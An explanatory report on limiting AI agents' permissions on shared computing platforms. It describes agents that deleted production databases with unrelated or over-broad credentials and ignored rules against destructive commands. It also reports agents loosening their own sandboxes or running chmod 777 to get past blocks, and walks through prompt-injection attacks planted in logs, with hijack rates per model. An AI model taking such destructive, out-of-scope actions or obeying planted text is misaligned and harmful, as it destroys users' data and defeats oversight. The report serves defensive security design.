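# Least Privilege and Per-Action Policy Checks for AI Agents that Operate Shared Computing Infrastructure

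## How shared computing platforms decide who may do what

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions needed for the current task. One way to enforce it is a per-action policy check, in which software compares each action with a set of rules before it takes effect, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The ideas behind both go back at least to the 1970s. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it selects an action, receives the result and continues until it signals that the task is done. Least privilege and policy checks matter for agents because people now let them operate supercomputers, Kubernetes clusters and cloud platforms that many groups share, usually with every permission of the person or service that started them.

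### Supercomputers

A supercomputer is a fixed stock of hardware that many research groups share. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) studies a high-performance computing (HPC) cluster at Harvard with more than 1,740 compute nodes, or individual computers. Between July 7 and August 1, 2026, 1,611 people submitted about seven million jobs to it.

A user first logs in to a login node, a shared computer for editing files, compiling code and preparing work. There the user writes a job script, which names the program to run and states how many processors and how much memory and time it will need. The batch scheduler, very often Slurm, puts the job in a queue (called a "partition" in Slurm) and starts it on compute nodes when enough of them are free. The job's priority depends on how long it has waited, its class of service and how much of the computing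 resources the user's group has recently used. Login nodes and compute nodes share the same filesystems, so the user, and any colleague with the right permissions, can open the job's results from a login node.

A site grants each project a budget of computing time, called an allocation, and usually a directory on the shared filesystem. It also lists the people who may use them. Each project is a tenant, meaning a group that shares the platform with other groups but whose work and data must stay separate from theirs. Researchers often belong to several projects at once, as Li (2026) points out in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*.

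File permissions and scheduler rules keep the projects apart. Every file has an owner, a group, and a record of whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. Many sites create one group per project. When a program opens a file, the operating system checks the program's user and groups against the file's permissions, and allows or refuses access. The scheduler uses a similar record of which users may charge jobs to which project, on which partitions and up to what limits. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Attestation is All You Need* that these systems favour performance and collaboration over strict separation of tenants.

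### Kubernetes clusters

Kubernetes also spreads work over many machines, but it mostly runs services that stay up indefinitely, such as websites and databases, whereas a supercomputer mostly runs jobs that finish. Programs run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. An engineer describes the desired state, such as three copies of a web server, and Kubernetes starts, stops and replaces containers until the actual state matches. All descriptions go to one component, the API server (an API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from others).

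A namespace is a compartment of the cluster, and a company might give each team or customer its own. Software accesses the API server through a service account. This is a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or token used by a program rather than a person. Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to accounts. A role lists verbs, such as "get" or "delete", and the kinds of object they apply to. A binding gives an account that role in a namespace.

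RBAC is fairly coarse, so Kubernetes has a further stage, admission control, which inspects the content of requests that RBAC has allowed. Podala Narasimha (2026) gives a good example in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design proposal without measurements. RBAC can control whether an account may change the number of running copies of a service, but not which numbers it may set. An admission rule can allow the change but reject zero, which would take the service down. Commercial cloud platforms follow broadly the same pattern, with the provider's own API in place of the API server.

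### Agents and tool calls

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a person by repeatedly calling tools. A tool call is one request by an agent, such as a shell command, a job submission or an API request, to read or change something outside the model. The model only produces text, so a program around it carries out these requests. The program gives the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model responds with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program then carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step.

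Nobody can therefore write down an agent's sequence of actions in advance, so an administrator can't review it as they would an ordinary script. Anything a tool returns, such as a log file, can influence the agent's next choice. This allows prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction.

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists its tools with plain-language descriptions and agents call them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all from between November 2024 and February 2026. Some tools are harmless. The *AI agent guide* for users of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, recommends an MCP server that gives agents the site's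 documentation, since they may otherwise lack information about storage quotas or Slurm partitions. Other MCP servers pass operations to the scheduler, and *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a few that accept only operations on a fixed list and cap the resources a job may request.

On shared platforms, agents mostly do three jobs:

- **Submitting work.** The agent turns a request such as "run this simulation at ten temperatures" into job scripts, sends them to the scheduler and watches them.
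- **Troubleshooting.** The agent reads the output and error messages of a failed job, edits the script or the code, and tries again. Li cites a system by Mondesire and colleagues that built and repaired more than 200 scientific software packages, with the compiler's complaints as the input to each next step.
- **Incident response.** An alert arrives from a production service, and the agent reads logs and metrics, then proposes a fix or applies one. Podala Narasimha has this work on Kubernetes chiefly in mind.

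### Authentication and authorization

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* established much of the vocabulary that the field still uses. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorize is to grant access to something. On a supercomputer, an SSH key (SSH is the usual program for logging in to a remote machine) or a university login authenticates the user, while file permissions and the scheduler's records determine what that user may do. An agent can easily be authenticated without being authorized. Surapani and colleagues write that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

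Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorizations a "principal", and it is also the unit of accountability. On a supercomputer, the principal is ordinarily the user's account, and an agent that the user starts on the login node is not a separate principal. Because agents and people shared accounts, Zheng and colleagues had to infer which commands on the login nodes came from an agent by tracing each process back to the program that launched it. They traced more than half of the job submissions in their comparison to users of agents.

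Computing centres have so far governed AI agents mainly through written rules, which vary between centres. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, as if they had typed it. NERSC, a US national computing centre, permits coding agents as assistants under a user's direction but forbids them any activity outside the approved project scope. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans autonomous AI workflows from its shared systems. All of these rules bind people, and if a user has two projects, ordinary file permissions don't show which one the agent is currently working on.

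### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for the design of protection mechanisms, and proposals for agents lean on three of them.

Least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder put it, gives every program and user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it is worth having even where nobody suspects an attack. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been refused, perhaps for years. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier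 check, since the permissions may have changed in between.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has only a request in everyday language, which may change partway through the task, and the permissions it needs depend on what the request means.

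A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, was in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write files there because it kept usage statistics in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

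The operating system identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler was entitled to write in SYSX, so no check failed. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to state which it was using for a given file. Tighter permissions would have helped only partly. If the licence had covered only the statistics file, the compiler could not have destroyed the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the output. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that names an object and permits its use. The user gives the compiler a ticket for one output file, and the compiler uses only that ticket to write there.

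### Policy decision points and policy enforcement points

Later work on zero trust supplies the standard names for the parts of a checking system. Zero trust is an approach to security that does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the organization's network. The older practice was to guard the edge of the network and give anyone who had logged in broad access inside it, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines zero trust around "least privilege per-request access decisions".

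Their model puts two components, a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point, between the requester and the resource. The policy decision point has two parts. A policy engine decides whether to grant the request, using the organization's rules and outside information such as the state of the requesting device. A policy administrator passes on the decision and issues any credential needed for the session. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and opens, monitors and closes the connection as instructed. In designs for agents, the decision is usually to allow the request, deny it or ask a person.

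Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain where these components should go. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is treated as trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. Because the checkpoint cannot apply rules to what happens beyond it, the zone should be as small as possible and the check should be as close as possible to what it protects.

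The publication is a little inconsistent about how often to make access decisions. Its definition refers to each request, while one of its tenets grants access per session and allows the requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently". The difference hardly matters for a person reading a document. But an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and something it reads partway through can change what it does, so approval at the start is weak evidence about later calls. This is the reason to check each tool call, for example in a gateway, a server that relays calls between agents and tools.

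### An agent with two projects

In an example from Li's paper, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. If the user starts the agent on the login node, one of the set-ups that Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* describes, the agent's commands run with the user's identity and group memberships, including those for both projects.

| Action by the agent | What the platform checks | Outcome | Does the task need it? |
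|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failed job's log in project A | Is the user in A's group? | Allowed | Yes |
| Submit a short test job charged to A | May the user charge jobs to A? | Accepted | Perhaps |
| Read a dataset in project B | Is the user in B's group? | Allowed | No |
| Submit a job charged to B | May the user charge jobs to B? | Accepted | No |
| Read a dataset in project C, where the user is not a member | Is the user in C's group? | Refused | No |

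The refusal in the last row shows the existing controls working as intended. The operating system checks every attempt to open a file, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. But least privilege is missing, because the system applies a rule based on the account and does not consider the user's request to look into one failed job.

An agent could enter project B for an innocent reason, perhaps to compare its job with a similar one that ran there without trouble. Or somebody could have planted an instruction in A's log. Li calls an agent in this second case a hijacked authorized agent, meaning one with valid credentials that planted text has turned to actions outside its task, each of which its account permits. In both cases the operating system and the scheduler may record only permitted activity by that user.

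The test job in project A is a different problem because the request does not say whether the agent may run it. A person who asks why a job failed may well want the agent to reproduce the failure, or may be saving the last hours of the allocation for something else. A rule strict enough to keep the agent out of project B would still have to determine whether to allow the test job.

The same example applies in Kubernetes if each project has a namespace and the user has a role in both. If the agent acts with the user's identity, the API server gives it the user's access to B. But an operations agent often has its own service account, and an administrator may have given that account roles in many namespaces so that the agent can help everyone. Podala Narasimha lists this arrangement as a confused-deputy threat. The agent is then in the same position as Hardy's compiler, and a user with no access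 to B could ask it about B's configuration and get an answer.

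## Damage by agents that hold more permission than the task needs

An agent can do serious damage on a shared platform without any attacker. It may misread an error message or choose a quick fix that a careful engineer would reject, and the platform carries out the action because the account has permission. The number of such accidents depends on how many actions agents take and how often those actions are wrong, and the damage from each one depends on what the account can reach. A measurement from Harvard's research cluster provides evidence about the number of accidents. The evidence about how much damage they do comes only from individual cases, a few of which the operators have described in detail.

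### Agents on Harvard's cluster

Zheng and colleagues traced commands on Harvard's shared accounts to agents or people by taking a full snapshot of the login nodes every five minutes and running a lighter monitor that read the list of running processes five times a second. They attributed a process to an agent if it traced back to a known agent product, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Copilot, and to a person if it traced back to a terminal session with no agent in between. They excluded all other processes.

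People who ran agents made up 19.5% of the users in the comparison but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs, 29.1% of processor time and 42.7% of GPU time. The paper attributes these shares sometimes to agents and sometimes to the users who run them. Attributing them to the users is safer, because someone who runs Claude Code may still submit jobs by hand.

Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, about 21 times the median of 0.17 for people. They also cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, apparently because they often submit a job just to test a script. Agents searched through directory trees about eight times as often per user as people did, and one agent searching a large tree can slow the shared filesystem for every project on the cluster. File permissions don't prevent this, because the agent reads only what its account is allowed to read.

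Zheng and colleagues also counted commands that delete or discard things:

| Command | Uses by agents | Uses per agent user | Uses by people | Uses per human user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -f` (delete files without asking) | 23,655 | 100.7 | 5,458 | 17.8 |
| Stop a running process | 5,612 | 40.1 | 24 | 3.0 |
| `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` (discard unsaved changes to code) | 1,726 | 8.3 | 141 | 4.5 |

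Each average covers only the users who issued the command at all. For process kills by people, that is eight users.

These figures give no reason to think that agents delete more per command than people do. The ratio for `rm -f` is 5.6 per user, well below the ratio of 21 for commands in general, though the two aren't strictly comparable because one is a count over the whole period and the other a rate per minute. An agent that issues many more commands will delete more files even if it is no more careless with each one, and much use of `rm -f` is ordinary tidying.

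Scripts often store a directory's name in a variable and delete the directory's contents with `rm -rf $VAR/`. If the variable is unset, the shell replaces it with an empty string, and the command becomes `rm -rf /`, which tells `rm` to delete the whole filesystem. Zheng and colleagues found that the variable was unset in 3.5% of the uses they observed. Common Linux versions of `rm` refuse that exact command, and file permissions protect other people's private files, so the usual result is probably an error message. But `rm` does not refuse `rm -rf /*`, and permissions don't protect files the account is allowed to delete. On a supercomputer, those can include files in a research group's shared project directory.

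When agents met a permission error, a failed security check or a missing package, they sometimes weakened a safeguard to get past it. Some ran `chmod 777`, which lets every user of the system read, change and execute a file. Others turned off the check on a remote server's identity, retried a command under `sudo` (which runs it with administrator rights if the account has them), or loosened their own sandbox, the restrictions that an agent product places on the agent's commands. Agents also ran computations on login nodes and changed the dates on old files so that the automatic clean-up would not delete them. One server they started was open to the public internet without a password. The paper gives no counts for any of this behaviour, or for the same behaviour by people, who were using `chmod 777` long before there were agents.

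In about three weeks, the researchers also found 127 exposed API keys, which programs use as passwords. On a login node, other users can often see the full command line of a running program, including any key in it. The key may also remain in logs and command histories. The researchers don't report how many of the 127 keys came from agents.

The measurement has limits. If somebody starts an agent from a terminal and the method does not recognize the product, it counts the agent as a person. The monitor misses commands that finish between two samples, as many deletions do, so the counts are probably too low for both groups. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that agent users and other users are different populations. Researchers who run many jobs and delete many files may have been more likely to adopt an agent. The study covered one cluster for less than four weeks, and it counted risky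 commands rather than damage.

The account's permissions allowed much of this behaviour. Users may open their own files to everyone, so the operating system lets their agents do it too. If the agent could write only to the current task's directory, a mistaken deletion could not affect files elsewhere, whatever the variable held. For the other behaviour, Zheng and colleagues suggest a check beneath the agent that refuses, for example, `chmod 777` on shared directories or any command line that contains a key. They warn that an agent can reach the same result through a script, so the operating system would also have to restrict what the agent's processes can access.

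### PocketOS and Railway

The public doesn't know how often agents cause serious accidents. Aaron Rose of Check Point suggested in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* that many more happen than are publicly reported, but he gave no figure and his company sells security products. The cases below show how accidents happen but don't measure how common they are.

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on. Crane, the founder, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, is the response from Railway, the hosting company.

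The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

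Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about what Railway's tokens could do. Crane wrote that users could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect had administrator access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had several narrower kinds and that this token was the broadest kind, with access to everything in the account. He conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the difference between them obvious. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, a user gets the broadest token by choosing "No workspace", which is easy to mistake for a limited option.

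Abdelwahab's remark that "the right scope existed" is true of environments but not of operations. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a version from before the accident, describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project, but it lists no token limited to particular operations, as Crane said. PocketOS presumably needed the token for the domains of its live service, so a project token would have had to cover the production environment. That token would have kept the agent out of other projects but, as far as the documentation shows, could still have deleted the production volume.

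The agent sent Railway's API one `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The API deleted the volume at once without requiring confirmation, whereas Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours and let the user undo it. Railway's staff knew of the difference. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same operation on April 13. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The post doesn't mention an agent, and the API was just as dangerous for people working in a hurry.

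Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. He fell back on a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

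Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Crane wrote before the recovery, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. But it is hard for customers to base a recovery plan on an off-site copy that they can't see and that the company can't confirm for more than a day.

Railway then changed the API so that data on volumes deleted through it remains recoverable for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

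The model chose an irreversible fix for a minor problem, used a credential unrelated to its task, and did not check what the volume contained. Crane's project rules told it not to guess and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, so written instructions alone were not enough. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a fluent explanation with no causal connection to what happened. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* makes this point. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but its writer reviewed the project files with Crane.

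Those mistakes led to the loss of the database because the token's permissions were too broad. Limiting the token to domain operations would have prevented the deletion, as would storing it where the agent could not read it. A policy check would also have worked if it covered direct API requests. The agent called the API with `curl`, a general-purpose command for sending web requests, so a gateway that checked only Railway's own agent tools would have missed the call. The 48-hour delay would have allowed the deletion but made it reversible.

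### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had an interruption in mid-December 2025 while its engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon and the press disagree mainly about who was to blame.

The Financial Times broke the story, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, they said that the engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon attributed the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). In its statement, Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and neither confirmed nor denied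 that Kiro deleted anything.

The newspaper also reported a second outage linked to AI tools. Amazon called this claim "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS, which is a much narrower denial.

The accounts nearly agree on permissions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorization by default but the employee had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the report that the tools had an operator's permissions and nobody else had to review their changes.

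Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. That is true, and it supports least privilege, which limits the damage no matter who makes the mistake. If the press account is accurate, the model rebuilt a live system when a smaller change would presumably have been enough, and its role allowed it to do so. A role without permission to delete production resources would have prevented the rebuild. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which might also have prevented it, depending on how closely the reviewer looked.

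An agent with few permissions can still contribute to damage by giving people bad advice. In a later statement about outages of its retail website, Amazon described an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon regards the cause as unrelated to AI and says its systems let the engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have. Limiting the agent's account would have made no difference, because the engineer was the one who acted on the advice.

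### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026 its founder lost the production database, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026). He was using Claude Code to set up a second website on AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes every resource listed there. Claude Code had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

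The accident took four steps:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing resources as missing and began to create duplicates. He noticed and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied an archive containing the real state file from his old computer.
3. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the real one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
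4. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one and said it would run `terraform destroy` as a cleaner method. That seemed sensible to him, and he let it go ahead.

The command deleted the network, the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of coursework. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

The missing state file only led to duplicates. The deletion also required the swapped file and the `destroy` command. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop that confused the automation. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had been running the agent with its permission prompts switched off, and that he saw the `destroy` command and did not stop it.

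The agent mistakenly went from deleting specific duplicates to deleting everything in a state file that it had just replaced. Grigorev says in the interview that he had told it not to touch production and to show him a list first. The agent had access to both sites, with no distinction between them in its permissions, and the restored state file covered production.

Requiring a person to approve every dangerous command might not have helped, since Grigorev knew about this one and agreed to it. He lacked the list of resources it would delete, which would have included the production database. Terraform normally shows that list and waits for confirmation, but his timeline mentions automatic approval. Deletion protection, an AWS setting that blocks deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, would have saved the database without relying on his attention. Credentials with no access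 to the course platform would have protected both the database and the rest of the platform.

Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection and now keeps backups outside both the database and Terraform. He also reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. In the interview he says that an agent should have no access to a production database, because a capable model can find a way around a blocked command. But he kept both sites in the same AWS account because he works alone and did not want the extra administration.

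## Instructions planted in logs, files and tool output

With prompt injection, an attacker can deliberately cause the kind of damage that PocketOS and DataTalks.Club suffered without being attacked. The attacker doesn't need the permissions that the attack uses, because the agent already has them.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the contents of every file and tool result as text. Markers show where each part comes from, and developers train models to follow the user and treat file contents and tool results as information. But this learned behavior sometimes fails. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization and a variant of the confused deputy. Like Hardy's compiler, which applied its own authority to a file name that a user supplied, a hijacked agent applies the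 user's authority to a stranger's instructions.

### Why an operations agent has to read untrusted text

As Li points out, an agent cannot simply discard a failed job's output as untrusted, because the output contains the evidence needed for the repair. The useful part of a log is often an instruction. For example, a compiler's error message may name the package to install or the option to add, and the user wants the agent to act on it. The agent therefore has to distinguish good advice from planted advice that is in the same file and written in the same style.

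Outsiders can write parts of many logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that any user whose input makes a cloud application fail can usually get text into its log, because the error message includes the input. The user doesn't need an account on the cloud platform. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same point about cloud storage, where whoever sends a request chooses the names of stored objects and many of the request's other details. The provider correctly records these details as sent, so an accurate log can contain an attack.

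### The hijacked authorized agent

Li defines a hijacked authorized agent as one that planted text has steered into actions that are permitted but outside its task. The definition assumes that the user deliberately starts the agent for a specific task, that the agent's access is valid, and that the scheduler and monitoring systems are trustworthy. It also assumes that the attacker has no administrator access, cannot alter the model, and can only influence what the agent reads, runs or receives. Attacks that need stolen credentials or a broken file permission are ordinary access-control failures and fall outside the definition.

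Li lists five footholds from which an attacker could do this on a supercomputer:

| Foothold | Examples |
|---|---|
| Influence over a scientific file | Simulation log, metadata field, README |
| Influence over output around the scheduler | A job's error messages, an accounting note |
| Control of a tool's description or output | Build helper, file converter, MCP server |
| Write access to shared storage or a shared node | Scratch space, cache |
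| Control of another agent | A message, an intermediate file |

The paper also describes five attack surfaces, the parts of the platform that an attack passes through. One is shared filesystems, where a planted passage can stay in a result file until an agent opens it, so the attacker and the victim need not be logged in at the same time. Li and colleagues add the temporary directory of a compute node that runs several users' jobs. An attacker needs a job on the same node to use it, but doesn't need access to the victim's project.

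Scheduler output is risky because an agent that reads it can usually run scheduler commands too. A hijacked agent could use up a project's allocation by submitting, enlarging or resubmitting jobs. Tools and software modules are a third attack surface, and a misleading description can influence the agent before the tool runs. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description or output) in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Because that figure covers only flagged servers, it doesn't show how common poisoned servers are overall.

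The remaining surfaces, cross-project reads and coordination between agents, mostly matter after the injection. When several agents cooperate, one can write a file, another can read protected data, and a third can send the data out, while each agent's own log may look ordinary.

### A poisoned log in project A

In the earlier example, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent why a job in project A failed. Suppose a colleague in project A wants some of project B's data but has no access to B.

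1. The colleague adds a passage to one of the job's input files, worded like the computing centre's troubleshooting advice. The job fails, and the program prints the passage in its error message.
2. The agent reads the log, as the user asked.
3. The passage directs the agent to compare the job with files in project B and to save a copy of them with its report in A's shared directory. The agent treats this as part of the diagnosis.
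4. The operating system confirms that the user belongs to both groups, and allows the read and the write. The colleague opens the report.

The agent may also find the real fault and repair the job, which leaves the user little reason to look further. The agent sends the model whatever it reads, so if the model runs on an outside company's servers, data from B has also left the site.

Li goes through the existing controls and asks what each one verifies and misses. Applied to this example, the comparison looks like this:

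| Control | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The user's identity | The decision to read B came from a log |
| File permissions | The user belongs to B's group | The task concerned only A |
| Quotas and accounting | Jobs are within the project's limits | Whether the user wanted a given job |
| Separation of users | Other users cannot reach this user's processes and private files | The agent never leaves the user's own session |
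| Network monitoring | Where data goes, and how much | B's data inside a normal encrypted request to the model |
| Action log | Which commands the agent ran | Whether the request or the planted text led to them |

These controls still limit the damage by keeping the agent out of project C. The action log comes closest to exposing the attack, since it would contain the read from B, and an investigator who knew the task could recognize that as odd. But the log has to be linked to a record of the task, which sites do not ordinarily keep. (Li and colleagues have since built a monitor, AEGIS, that compares an agent's behaviour with limits derived from its task.)

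A general list of forbidden commands may not help much either. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tested coding agents that read poisoned output while repairing software. The planted action took effect in 47 of 75 runs when the agents had full authority, and in 46 of 75 with a conventional list of forbidden operations. The list did not include the planted actions because they were ordinary operations inside the code repository.

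### Planted text on Kubernetes

On Kubernetes, containers write their own logs. A tenant who controls one container can therefore write text for an operations agent that serves the whole cluster to read, and that agent may have access to other tenants' namespaces.

Podala Narasimha sorts the threats to agents on Kubernetes into ten classes. Four of them are routes for planted content:

- A log line or an annotation (a note attached to a Kubernetes object) directs the agent to delete, scale or reconfigure a service.
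- A tool's description or result contains hidden instructions, which its supplier may add after a team has approved the tool.
- The agent saves planted text in its long-term memory, where it influences later sessions.
- Another agent impersonates a trusted one, or passes on instructions that somebody planted in its own input.

Two more classes, data theft and execution of malicious code that the agent wrote, are likely results of an injection. The other four are harmful use of a legitimate tool, the confused deputy, runaway repair loops, and actions that nobody can trace to a requester. Planted text can trigger these too, but they also happen without an attacker.

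The paper assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later tool call and its arguments. In Podala Narasimha's words, "we grant the attacker the agent." This is a rule for designing controls, not a prediction of how often injections succeed. Training, written instructions and filters make misbehaviour less likely, but an attacker can search for the cases where they fail, and a control that depends on the agent's good behaviour would fail in those cases too. A team that relied on this pessimistic assumption alone could set permissions too narrow for useful work.

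Podala Narasimha also uses a rule of thumb that the software developer Simon Willison popularized and Meta later formalized. Under this rule, serious harm usually requires an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and can make changes or communicate externally. Removing any one of these greatly limits the damage. An agent that repairs production services normally has all three, and it can't avoid reading untrusted content.

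### Tests on operations agents

Neither Li nor Podala Narasimha reports an attack rate. Li planned to measure one for supercomputers with a benchmark called TaskBound. It would pair each user task with a task policy, a set of explicit rules on what the task may involve, and automatically check whether the agent broke them. It would also record whether the agent finished the work, since a defence that blocks all work is useless. TaskBound was under development in July 2026 and had no public release by early December. The nearest public benchmark for supercomputers, MSKazemi's *AOBench*, uses simulated Slurm tools to test whether agents respect roles and permissions, but does not test whether planted text can redirect them.

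There is better evidence for cloud platforms. Shah placed 32 texts containing planted commands, and 10 harmless ones, in realistic AWS logs and error reports. Eight models then acted as debugging agents, with tools to read the logs and run commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so nothing ran. Each model saw each text five times, which gives 160 trials with planted commands and 50 without. The table shows the results when the model's instructions allowed it to fix problems:

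| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
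| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as after poisoned ones, so only the word-for-word copies of planted commands are clear evidence of hijacking. Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the poisoned trials and in none of the harmless ones. It recognized the injection in 72% of the poisoned trials, so noticing an attack did not always keep it from doing something risky. However, Shah counted any command that matched a list of text patterns as dangerous, so some of Sonnet's commands may have been reasonable repairs.

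GPT-4o was much more likely to follow planted text when it was disguised. It ignored a text with an obvious marker in all five trials but followed one that imitated an official repair procedure in all five. Disguise also helped the texts get past filters. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, although the filters detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log.

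Telling the models to investigate without fixing anything reduced word-for-word copying to between 0% and 1.9% for every model except Llama, which still copied 30% of the time. An agent that follows this instruction can only write reports, but a planted repair could still reach an engineer through a report, much as outdated wiki advice reached the engineer at Amazon.

Shah wrote the planted texts by hand and did not test agents in production. Some of the models were already old when the tests ran in April 2026. The commands tool accepted any command, so an agent with fewer tools would be safer than these figures suggest.

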